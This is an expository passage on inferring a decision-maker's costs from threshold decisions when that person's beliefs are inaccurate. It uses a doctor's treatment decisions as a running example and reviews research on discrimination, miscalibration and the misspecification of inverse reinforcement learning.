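The same equation applies to one expert who makes decisions about two groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest splitting the doctor's decisions by a sensitive attribute, such as whether the patient has insurance, and estimating a separate cost parameter for each group. They write that if the parameters differ, one might conclude that the doctor is unfair to one of the groups.

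Laidlaw and Russell connect this to a fairness criterion called group calibration, or sufficiency. Decisions meet the criterion if they come from applying one cut-off to a risk score, and patients with the same score are equally likely to have the condition regardless of group. They prove that a decision-maker with the same cost parameter for every group meets the criterion.

It is hard to tell from outcomes alone whether an expert uses different thresholds for different groups. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least 20%. Of the patients she treats, half of the insured have a 30% risk and half have a 70% risk, while all the uninsured have a 30% risk. Then 50% of the treated insured patients are having an attack, against 30% of the treated uninsured. She seems to demand more evidence before treating the insured, although her threshold is the same for both groups. Statisticians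 call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average treated patient may be far from the threshold, and how far depends on the mix of patients. Laidlaw and Russell's method avoids this problem by locating the threshold itself.

The method also works when the groups really do differ in risk. If fewer uninsured patients are having attacks, a doctor with accurate beliefs will treat fewer of them, but her threshold on q will still be 20% in both groups.

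It does not require her beliefs to be accurate, either, as long as she is equally wrong about both groups. The problem arises when she is wrong about only one. Suppose a doctor has a cost ratio of 4 for everyone, and 10% of each group in her hospital is having an attack. She is right about the insured but thinks that only 5% of the uninsured are having one. For the uninsured only, her k is 0.47 and her threshold is 35%, as in the earlier example of this mistake. The analyst infers cost ratios of 4 for the insured and 1.9 for the uninsured, so she appears to consider a missed attack less than half as serious when the patient has no insurance.

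Several other doctors would make the same decisions. Every doctor in the table has accurate beliefs about insured patients and a cost ratio of 4 for those patients.

| Believed base rate for the uninsured (true rate 10%) | Cost ratio for the uninsured | Threshold for the uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 8 | 35% |
| 5% | 4 | 35% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 35% |
| 17% | 1 | 35% |

The doctor in the top row considers it worse to miss an attack in an uninsured patient than in an insured one, but treats uninsured patients less readily.

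An expert can also have the same threshold for two groups when her costs for them differ. If a doctor's cost ratio is 4 for the insured and 2 for the uninsured, but she overestimates the odds of an attack by a factor of two for the uninsured, her threshold is 20% in both groups.

Her decisions would then meet the group calibration criterion, because the true probability q is a score of the required kind and she applies one cut-off to it. A hospital can therefore compare thresholds to check whether its doctors apply the same standard of risk to everyone, without assuming anything about the doctors' beliefs. It does need an assumption about beliefs to infer what the doctors care about.

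### Prejudice and false beliefs

Economists call it taste-based discrimination when a manager rejects minority applicants because he dislikes them, and statistical discrimination when he rejects them because he believes they are less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that economists typically assume the beliefs behind statistical discrimination are accurate. People may be wrong about a group's productivity, or about how a signal such as a test score relates to productivity in that group.

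In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues show, in theory and in an experiment, that researchers who don't account for such mistaken beliefs will classify them as taste. For example, the doctor who underestimated the uninsured patients' base rate has a different threshold for each group. Accurate beliefs cannot explain the difference, so these researchers attribute it to a difference in costs.

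An isodiscrimination curve, as Bohren and colleagues define it, is a set of preferences and beliefs that all produce the same amount of discrimination. The four rows of the table are points on one such curve. At each point, the doctor's relative k for the uninsured multiplied by her relative cost ratio for them is 0.47.

Bohren and colleagues also reviewed the empirical literature on discrimination in economics from 1990 to 2018. Most papers discussed the two traditional explanations and tried to tell them apart, but fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs. A finding of taste-based discrimination from this period therefore usually rests on an unexamined assumption that the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate. Such findings may still be correct, since some of the managers and officials studied may have had accurate beliefs.

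False beliefs about a signal can distort the inferred cost ratio as much as a false base rate. Suppose a doctor knows that 10% of uninsured patients are having an attack, but suspects them of exaggerating and gives their symptoms half the proper weight. Her cost ratio of 4 then looks like 1.8, as it did for the doctor who underweighted everyone's evidence. Her decisions would be very hard to distinguish from those of the doctor who has the base rate wrong.

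A decision-maker may also examine some people more closely than others, and the analyst does not see what the decision-maker learns. In *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, Martin and Marx (2022) derive conditions on average outcomes that reveal prejudice whatever the decision-maker learned about the individuals in each group. They apply their test to two studies of the labour market, a laboratory experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2014) and a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004).

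Rambachan's misranking test shows how average outcomes can be informative in this way. Suppose 22% of the insured patients a doctor treats are having an attack, compared with 28% of the uninsured patients she sends home. If her beliefs are accurate, no single threshold c is consistent with both figures, however closely she examined either group.

But this reasoning protects the analyst only against private information, not false beliefs. The doctor who thinks that 5% of uninsured patients are having an attack treats insured patients with a 22% chance of one and sends home uninsured patients with a 28% chance, even though the costs are the same for both groups.

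Her choices can still bound the difference in her costs if the analyst can bound the error in her beliefs. Her inferred cost ratio for the uninsured is 0.47 times her ratio for the insured. Beliefs alone would explain this difference only if she underestimated the odds for the uninsured by a factor of 2.1 relative to the insured. If the analyst is confident that her relative error is at most a factor of 1.5, her true cost ratio for the uninsured is at most 0.71 times her ratio for the insured, so her costs still differ between the two groups.

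### Different causes, different remedies

The law may treat the two causes differently. According to UCLA Economics, taste-based discrimination is prohibited, while statistical discrimination is occasionally tolerated, as when older people pay more for life insurance. A hospital that wants to change its doctors' behaviour has a more practical reason to distinguish the causes, because a remedy for one can fail or backfire when applied to the other.

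The obvious remedy for a false base rate is to tell the doctor the true one. If the doctors in the table all accept that 10% of uninsured patients are having an attack, their thresholds for those patients change as follows:

| Cost ratio for the uninsured | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 20% |
| 1.9 | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 35% | 50% |

After receiving the information, the doctor with equal costs uses a 20% threshold for both groups, and the doctor whose beliefs were already right doesn't change her thresholds. For the doctor in the last row, the gap between the thresholds widens, because her exaggerated idea of the risk had partly made up for how little she minded missing an attack.

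The doctor who discounts the symptoms of uninsured patients needs to learn that chest pain means the same in both groups, for instance by following up the uninsured patients she sent home. Telling her the base rate would not help, because she already knows it.

If the cause is a difference in costs, the hospital can change the incentives. Suppose needless treatment costs the doctor 1 unit, so her private cost of a missed attack equals her cost ratio. For the doctor whose ratio for uninsured patients is 1.9, a penalty of 2.1 for each missed attack among them lowers her threshold to 20%. The same penalty lowers the misinformed doctor's threshold only to 26%.

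A larger penalty of 4.4 would also bring the misinformed doctor's threshold to 20%. But if she later learns the true base rate while the penalty is still in force, her threshold for the uninsured falls to 11%, and she starts to overtreat them. If the hospital can't tell whether beliefs or costs are causing the gap, it learns more by correcting beliefs first and then measuring the thresholds again, because any remaining gap is better evidence about costs.

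### Experts who differ in skill

Two experts can also choose differently because one reads the evidence better. Marx (2022), in *An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice*, studies police officers who decide whether to search a driver. The quality of an officer's information, which Marx calls discernment, determines a frontier of possible results, and better information pushes it outwards. Variation along a frontier gives information about the officer's cost of searching. If that cost differs by the driver's race, Marx counts the difference as prejudice, and the paper finds suggestive evidence of prejudice against Hispanic drivers. A version of the test remains valid for officers with more discernment. As with the insured and uninsured patients, a false belief about one group of drivers could be mistaken for a difference in cost.

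The most detailed attempt to separate skill from costs is *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022). It studies radiologists who look for pneumonia in chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The figures here come from the 2021 version, which covers 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists who work at the same place and time should see similar patients. The records show whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but they don't reliably show whether a diagnosed patient had it, because it is often impossible to tell after antibiotics. Chan and colleagues count a case as missed if the patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days.

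Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, 100 extra diagnoses should reduce misses by somewhere between 0 and 100, because each additional diagnosis could prevent at most one miss.

Differences between patients do not seem to explain this. In the 44 of 104 local units where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the figure was 34, although the patients' recorded characteristics predicted only about 2. Radiologists who diagnose more must therefore be less skilled on average.

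Chan and colleagues explain why with a model of each radiologist's choice. The patient's condition is a number v that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the patient has pneumonia if v is above a fixed level, which they estimate at 1.635. The radiologist sees a signal w with the same kind of distribution. Her skill, α, is the correlation between w and v. She diagnoses pneumonia when w is at least

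τ = [1.635 − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)] / α,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − c) is the point on the bell curve with a share 1 − c of the distribution below it. This is the threshold rule again. At w = τ the radiologist's probability of pneumonia is exactly c, but the signal that produces this probability depends on her skill.

The average estimated skill is 0.85 and the average estimated cost ratio is 6.71, which makes c about 13%. The table applies the formula to two radiologists with this cost ratio, one at the 10th percentile of skill and one at the 90th.

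| Skill (α) | Signal threshold (τ) | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed | Cost ratio inferred if the analyst assumes a skill of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.19 | 11.8% | 1.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.93 | 1.31 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5.2 |

The less skilled radiologist is less sure about each patient. Because missing pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, she diagnoses more people than the more skilled radiologist does, and she still misses more cases. An analyst who ignored skill would mistakenly conclude that she dislikes missing pneumonia more.

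Chan and colleagues then simulated radiologists with equal skill but different costs. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them equal costs instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. (The reductions need not add up to 100%, because skill and costs jointly determine the threshold.)

### What separates skill from costs

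Because patients are assigned almost at random, the share with pneumonia is the same for every radiologist. That share, together with a radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate, determines her true positive rate and false positive rate. Under the bell-curve model, only one level of skill is consistent with each pair of rates, and only one cost ratio would lead a radiologist with that skill to choose that pair. If skill had two dimensions, so that one radiologist was better at recognising healthy lungs and another at recognising diseased ones, the two rates would no longer be enough to determine a radiologist's skill and cost ratio.

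The method also depends on patients with missed pneumonia coming back to a veterans' hospital. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis with patients who used these hospitals more than others, and with misses counted only among patients likely to be admitted. The main results changed little.

A further assumption is that every radiologist knows how common pneumonia is and how skilled she is. If they all overestimated the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 2, the average cost ratio would be 3.4 instead of 6.71. But the relative differences between radiologists would stay the same, because they would all share the error. The estimated ratios at the 10th and 90th percentiles are 5.60 and 7.91, and the second would still be 1.4 times the first.

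Radiologists' mistakes about their own skill do not cancel when they are compared with each other, because the mistakes differ from one radiologist to the next. For example, a radiologist might have a skill of 0.76 and a cost ratio of 6.71 but believe that her skill is 0.93. She would then set her signal threshold at 1.31 instead of the correct 1.19, and the method would estimate her cost ratio as 5.1. That is below the 10th percentile of the estimates, so overconfidence alone could make an ordinary radiologist seem to care unusually little about missed cases.

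Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a radiologist's belief about her skill from her costs. In an appendix, they assign every radiologist a cost ratio of 6.71 and calculate what each would have to believe about her own skill. These beliefs mostly track actual skill, but the less skilled radiologists tend to overestimate theirs. For a minority, the threshold is so low that no belief about skill could explain it at that cost ratio. For the others, the differences that the main analysis attributes to preferences could equally come from how well the radiologists know their own skill.

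Chan and colleagues show that, at a given level of skill, the same departure from the best threshold harms patients equally whether it comes from costs or from a false belief. But the remedy depends on the cause. An overconfident radiologist might change her threshold if she saw her own miss rate, but a colleague who simply minds misses less would not.

Differences in skill also make uniform rules risky. Using the average cost ratio of 6.71 to weigh the mistakes, Chan and colleagues calculate that setting one signal threshold for all radiologists would reduce false alarms but increase missed cases, making the overall result worse. A planner who wrongly assumed equal skill would expect the same policy to improve results modestly. Letting the threshold vary with skill would help slightly. If two radiologists' errors were independent, pooling their readings would achieve 35% of the gain from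 eliminating all mistakes.

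## What follows when the belief assumption is wrong

The harm from a mistaken cost estimate depends on its use. The doctor who still assumes her former hospital's base rate has a cost ratio of 4, so her c is 0.20, but she treats patients whose true probability is at least 10%. An analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate therefore reports a c of 0.10 and a cost ratio of 9. The analyst is wrong about both the doctor's beliefs and her costs, but for some uses the two errors cancel.

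### Copying the doctor's decisions

Suppose the hospital wants a program that recommends treatment for the patients she would treat, for the nights when she is away. The program calculates each patient's true probability of an attack and recommends treatment if it is at least 10%. She would treat the same patients, because she estimates a 20% chance for anyone whose true probability is 10%.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from their actions. One use is imitation, as in the program at the hospital. There it hardly matters whether the inferred goals are the real ones, as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. The other use is to learn what the person actually prefers.

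The program also copies the doctor's mistake, but it does no more harm than she was already doing. Both treat a patient at 15%, although by her own values she should not.

The errors cancel only if the program applies the 0.10 threshold to true probabilities. If it applies the threshold to the doctor's own probabilities, her error counts twice. When she gives a patient a 10% chance, the true probability is 4.7% (odds of 1/9 divided by 2.25). The program would recommend treating that patient, although she has never treated anyone whose true probability was below 10%.

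### Uses that need the true cost

Laidlaw and Russell give three reasons for estimating c instead of just predicting decisions. An analyst may want to predict behaviour in a new setting, check whether doctors weigh errors as the guidelines recommend, or find a better rule than the one an imperfect doctor follows. All three involve using the inferred cost separately from the belief that went with it.

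Take the new setting first. Suppose the doctor moves again and goes on assuming that 20% of arrivals are having a heart attack.

| True base rate at the new hospital | Threshold the analyst predicts | Her actual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% |

The prediction is right only where the analyst collected the data. At the hospital with a base rate of 20%, the expert's belief becomes accurate, but the analyst's estimate of her threshold is still half its true value.

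Suppose the guideline recommends a cost ratio of 4. The doctor's ratio is also 4, but the analyst reports 9, so the hospital tells her to worry less about missed attacks. If she obeys and divides her ratio by 2.25, it falls to about 1.8 and her threshold rises to 20%. Her decisions now match the guideline. But when she learns the true base rate, her threshold rises to 36%, and she starts sending home patients whom the guideline says to treat.

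The search for a better rule can fail in the same way. If a course corrects the doctor's base rate, she stops treating patients between 10% and 20%. A decision tool with a 10% threshold would recommend treating them again and present this as her preference.

### What the wrong threshold costs

Consider a patient with a true probability of 15%. With c = 0.20, the expected cost of treating is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17, and the expected cost of not treating is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. The tool recommends treatment, so it adds 0.05. In general the excess cost of treating a patient whose true probability q is below c is

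c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q.

Treating a hundred such patients instead of none adds a total cost of 5, equivalent to 25 needless treatments at 0.20 each. Counting outcomes gives the same answer. Treating all hundred means 85 needless treatments, while treating none means 15 missed attacks. Each missed attack is as bad as four needless treatments, so the 15 are equivalent to 60 needless treatments, which is 25 fewer than 85.

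The total loss depends on how many patients fall between the tool's threshold and the right one. If they are spread evenly over that range, their average excess cost is half the range's width. Halving the error in c therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, because it halves both the number of wrongly treated patients and their average excess cost. If a tenth of all patients lie evenly between 10% and 20%, the loss is equivalent to 25 needless treatments per 1,000 patients.

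An equally large error in the other direction does more harm per patient. If the doctor's odds had been 2.25 times too low, the analyst would have reported a c of 0.36, and the tool would leave patients with risks between 20% and 36% untreated. The excess cost would be up to 0.16 for each of them, compared with at most 0.10 for each patient overtreated because of the opposite error. Whether the total is larger depends on how many patients have risks between 20% and 36%.

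A trial of the tool will not reveal the problem if the hospital scores it with the inferred cost. With c = 0.10, treating the patient at 15% appears to cost 0.085 and not treating appears to cost 0.135. The trial would record a saving of 0.05 for each such patient, when the tool actually loses 0.05.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who cannot defend the assumption that k = 1 may still be able to defend a limit on k. Suppose the doctor's odds are at most K times too high or K times too low, so that k lies between 1/K and K. The true cost ratio is the inferred ratio divided by k, and therefore

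inferred ratio / K ≤ true ratio ≤ inferred ratio × K.

With an inferred ratio of 9 and K = 2, the true ratio is between 4.5 and 18, and c is between 5.3% and 18.2%. These ranges allow only for errors in belief. If the analyst also knows only that the threshold is between 8% and 12%, the inferred ratio is between 7.3 and 11.5, and the true ratio is between 3.7 and 23. Observing more decisions would locate the threshold more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about her beliefs.

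Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the question. Each question has a critical cost ratio at which its answer changes. If the inferred ratio differs from the critical one by more than a factor of K, the error in the belief assumption does not change the answer.

| Question, with an inferred ratio of 9 | Critical ratio | Answer with K = 2 | Answer is safe if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|
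| Does she consider a missed attack worse than needless treatment? | 1 | Yes | 9 |
| Would she want to treat a patient at 25%? | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Is her ratio at least 4? | 4 | Yes | 2.25 |
| Would she want to treat a patient at 15%? | 5.7 | Unsettled | 1.6 |
| Is her ratio at least 6? | 6 | Unsettled | 1.5 |

The last column is worth reporting even if the analyst has no firm view about K, because readers can compare it with their own views about K. It also shows how little error it takes to overturn some conclusions. The doctor in the example has k = 2.25, so her true ratio of 4 lies just outside the range for K = 2, and an analyst who chose that K would wrongly rule out the true ratio.

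A K of 2 would be hard to defend for most of the American practitioners in the earlier survey, whose median estimates implied a k of between 2.4 and more than 25. With K = 25, an inferred ratio of 9 would mean the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 225, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about costs from the decisions. But these errors all ran in the same direction. If the analyst has reason to think that a doctor only overestimates, and by no more than a factor of 2, the range is 4.5 to 9, which is half as wide on a logarithmic scale as it would be if the doctor could err by that factor in either direction. Asking for probabilities or changing the stakes can narrow it further.

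### When the tool's probabilities are wrong too

A tool with the right cost can still do harm if its probabilities are inaccurate. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) ask which threshold to use when the costs are known but the probabilities may be off by up to α. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the benefit lost by not using the threshold that would have been best given the actual errors in the probabilities.

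If every predicted probability is within α of the observed frequency, and c is between α and 1 − α, the threshold should stay at c. Raising it makes the worst case of undertreatment worse, and lowering it makes the worst case of overtreatment worse. So if c = 0.20 and predictions may be off by up to 10 percentage points, the tool should still recommend treatment when the predicted probability is at least 20%.

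The threshold should move only when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose c is 0.05 and α is 0.08. Treating someone can lose at most 0.05, because no patient's risk is below zero. But a patient with a predicted risk just under 5% might have a true risk of 13%, so not treating them could lose 0.08. The two worst-case losses are equal at a predicted risk of 2c − α, or 2%, so the threshold should move there. If α is 0.10 or more, the best policy is to treat everyone.

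Rothblum and Yona also consider a weaker guarantee, in which only the average error is at most α. Under this guarantee, the threshold falls much faster once c is below α, because a few patients may have very large errors.

Tests of the idea used records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury and a model that predicted death within six months. When the model was trained on only a few patients, the adjusted threshold gave better results than the ordinary one. When it was trained on many, adjusting for a large error did more harm than good. In another test, the model had no data on which patients had suffered a lack of oxygen, and its probabilities for those patients were poor. At some thresholds, using it was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Allowing for an average error of 20 percentage points practically removed that harm.

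This method takes the costs as given, so it cannot correct an error in an inferred cost and may make its effect worse. Suppose predictions may be off by 12 points. With the doctor's true c of 0.20, the tool's threshold should stay at 20%, but with the inferred c of 0.10, the formula lowers it to 8%.

Limiting the error in percentage points also differs from limiting the error in odds. If a doctor's odds can be wrong by a factor of at most K = 2, her belief can be between 5.3% and 18.2% when the true probability is 10%, an error of at most about 8 points. When the true probability is 1%, the error can be at most about 1 point. An analyst who says that a doctor's beliefs about a rare disease are accurate to within 10 points is therefore allowing the doctor's odds to be about 12 times too high when the true risk is 1%.

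### Inferring beliefs and costs together

A range doesn't show which values of k between its limits are more plausible. A Bayesian analyst would state how plausible each value is and use the expert's decisions to update estimates of both beliefs and costs. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model of this kind that describes a person by what they believe, what they like, how they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act. The model starts with a prior probability for each combination of these traits, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions given that combination, and rescales the results to get the posterior.

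In one example, someone takes an unnecessarily long route through a small grid of streets and eats at a vegetarian café. A noodle shop on the way is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop. The model allows for both explanations. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker was sure the noodle shop was open, but gives no evidence about whether the walker likes them if the walker knew it was closed.

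Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched people's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. This shows that the model's inferences about other people are similar to those people make, but not that either are correct, because there was no real walker whose beliefs anyone could check. Evans and colleagues say a better standard is a priority for later work.

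In the doctor's case, the same method can rule out every pair of k and cost ratio whose product is not 9. The remaining pairs all make the data equally likely, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

For example, suppose two analysts both think beforehand that her cost ratio is 9 with a probability of 20%, 4 with 50% and 1 with 30%. They disagree about her beliefs. The first gives k values of 1, 2.25 and 9 probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The second has more faith in doctors and gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. Both treat k and the cost ratio as independent. After enough decisions to fix the threshold at 10%, they conclude:

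| Odds distortion (k) | Cost ratio | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30% | 64% |
| 2.25 | 4 | 61% | 30% |
| 9 | 1 | 9% | 6% |

A million more patients would not bring them any closer. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* states the general principle that explanations that predict the same behaviour never change in relative probability.

The calculation is just as simple for continuous priors. Suppose the logarithm of k follows a bell curve centred on zero, the logarithm of the cost ratio follows one centred on ln 4, and both have a standard deviation of ln 2. This gives a probability of about two thirds that k is within a factor of 2 of its accurate value. With unlimited data, the threshold is known exactly and the posterior for the cost ratio is centred on 6, halfway between 4 and 9 on the logarithmic scale, but its 95% range is still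 2.3 to 15.7.

Even a flat prior requires a choice of scale. A prior that is flat in k gives values near 9 nine times as much weight, relative to values near 1, as a prior that is flat in the logarithm of k. Evans and colleagues used independent flat priors over limited intervals, which is a reasonable way to explore a model but still a substantive assumption about people. An analyst who reports a posterior for the doctor's costs should therefore also report the prior for the doctor's beliefs and show how the posterior changes under a different prior.

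### Why simplicity does not settle the question

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for inferring preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's false beliefs, biases and limits. In the doctor's case, the reward function corresponds to her costs, and k is part of the planner.

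Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. That planner is absurd, and a preference for simple explanations might seem to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They then consider three absurd accounts of a person, which for the doctor would be:

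- She wants nothing at all, and follows her rule mechanically.
- She wants to do precisely what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing precisely what she does, and always fails.

Any account that reproduces her decisions is enough to work out her whole decision rule, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that rule. Each of the three absurd accounts needs only that rule and a few extra lines, so each is close to the shortest possible. A sensible account can be shorter by no more than the length of those lines.

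A similar argument shows that we cannot even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse both the doctor's preferences and her way of choosing in any sensible account of her, she welcomes missed attacks but always picks the option that is worst by her own standards. Her decisions are unchanged, and the program is only two reversals longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct account has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, for example that an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Without the conjecture, the sensible account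 might tie with the absurd ones, and simplicity still couldn't identify it.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody needs simplicity to reject the idea that a doctor wants to harm her patients and keeps failing. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and claim only that we cannot get them from observation and simplicity. But common sense does not tell us whether the doctor has a ratio of 9 and accurate beliefs or a ratio of 4 and an outdated base rate, because both are sensible. If either account is simpler, it is the one with accurate beliefs, since it has no distortion to describe, but in this case that account is false.

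Another reply is to gather other kinds of behaviour, such as her answers to questions or her response to penalties. The theorem already covers these, because it supposes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including how she would answer a question. To use her stated probabilities, the analyst must assume that she acts on them, and to use penalties, that she adds them to her private costs. These methods can still be useful, because the analyst can choose the one whose assumption is easiest to believe.

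A third reply is to restrict how a person can go wrong. Laidlaw and Russell accept that costs generally cannot be learned from imperfect decisions, but they recover c exactly for a doctor who ignores known features and otherwise chooses the best rule. Learning the restriction from data is harder. In 2019, Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

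The post on preference uncertainty explains why the problem is worse here than in physics. Someone could claim that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nothing could refute this, but it would not matter much because both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also give the same predictions, but a machine trying to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it accepted. In an example from a reader's comment, someone who drinks coffee every morning may simply want it, or may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A helpful machine would make more coffee in the first case and less in the second.

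### Which errors a method can tolerate

Researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value have the analyst's problem on a larger scale. They infer a reward function from sequences of actions, using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. They usually assume that people act optimally, or with some random noise around the optimum. Nobody thinks this is quite true, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred rewards become useless.

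Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for one version of the question. The researcher first decides which reward functions are close enough to count as equivalent. A behavioural model tolerates an error if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one. They require that the model could recover the rewards, up to equivalence, if it were correct, and that the person never does anything the model rules out. They prove that the model then tolerates an error exactly when the error has the same effect as replacing each reward function with an equivalent one.

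A constant odds distortion has the same effect as multiplying the doctor's cost ratio by k, so the analyst recovers the exact ratio only if k = 1. The analyst might instead need to know only whether she considers a missed attack worse than needless treatment, which depends on whether the ratio is above or below 1. A constant k of 2.25 can still give the wrong answer, because it turns a ratio of 0.6 into 1.35. Beliefs that are correct at 50% but otherwise too moderate or too extreme don't cause this error, because they raise the ratio to a positive power, which never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. The analyst can therefore be badly wrong about how far such a doctor's ratio is from 1 and still be right about which mistake she thinks is worse.

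*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a wide class of behavioural models, including the most common ones. It also argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

### Small errors in the model

Even a small error in the model of a person's behavior can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and for every possible reward function. The observed actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take. Even so, the squared error in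 the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The construction works by changing the person's behaviour only at the precise actions that the researcher happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and they look for conditions that exclude this behaviour. Their positive result requires the logarithm of the probability of each action to be a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the unknown reward parameters, both for the real person and in the model. If λ measures that curvature, then

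expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/λ) × average divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, given the true reward. The result also assumes that someone with the correct model could identify the reward uniquely.

This result extends to people with false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. The divergence is then at most proportional to the error in those beliefs, so better knowledge of the beliefs gives a tighter bound on the reward error. But the constant of proportionality can be large because it grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a person gives to the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.9 this factor is 100, and with γ = 0.99 it is 10,000.

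In simulations, the errors were smaller than the bound allows. Some simulated people crossed a grid in which 30% of moves went astray, and believed they had more control than they did. Others landed a spacecraft with a false idea of how strongly its engines pushed. In both tasks, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from 10 real people, who tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their model less like a near-perfect pilot and more like these people, the inferred reward steadily improved. The experiments are a mild test, because only one number was unknown in each task, such as the position of the landing pad.

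The theorem is harder to use than it looks, as the doctor shows. Suppose her decisions scatter around her threshold, so that the log odds of her treating a patient are

logit q + ln k + ln(cost ratio).

An analyst who assumes k = 1 will attribute the whole of ln k to the doctor's costs. The error in the logarithm of the cost ratio is then exactly ln k, which is small when her beliefs are nearly accurate, consistent with the theorem. But the divergence in the bound compares her behaviour with what the model predicts for a doctor with her true cost ratio. The analyst does not know that ratio and so cannot calculate the divergence. The analyst can measure how well the model fits with the inferred ratio, but it fits perfectly whatever k is. To show that the divergence is small, the analyst needs evidence about the doctor's beliefs from another source.

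The curvature condition also fails for some doctors. If nearly every patient a doctor sees is a clear-cut case, changing her cost ratio barely alters the probability that she treats, so λ is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic mistake without noticing.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the damage done by people's irrationality with the damage done by misunderstanding it. In simulated tasks, including one with cars, a learner given a correct model of a person's irrationality did somewhat better or worse depending on the kind of irrationality. A learner that modelled everyone as rational apart from random noise did far worse, by much more than the differences between kinds. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see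 a larger one further away. The second learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one.
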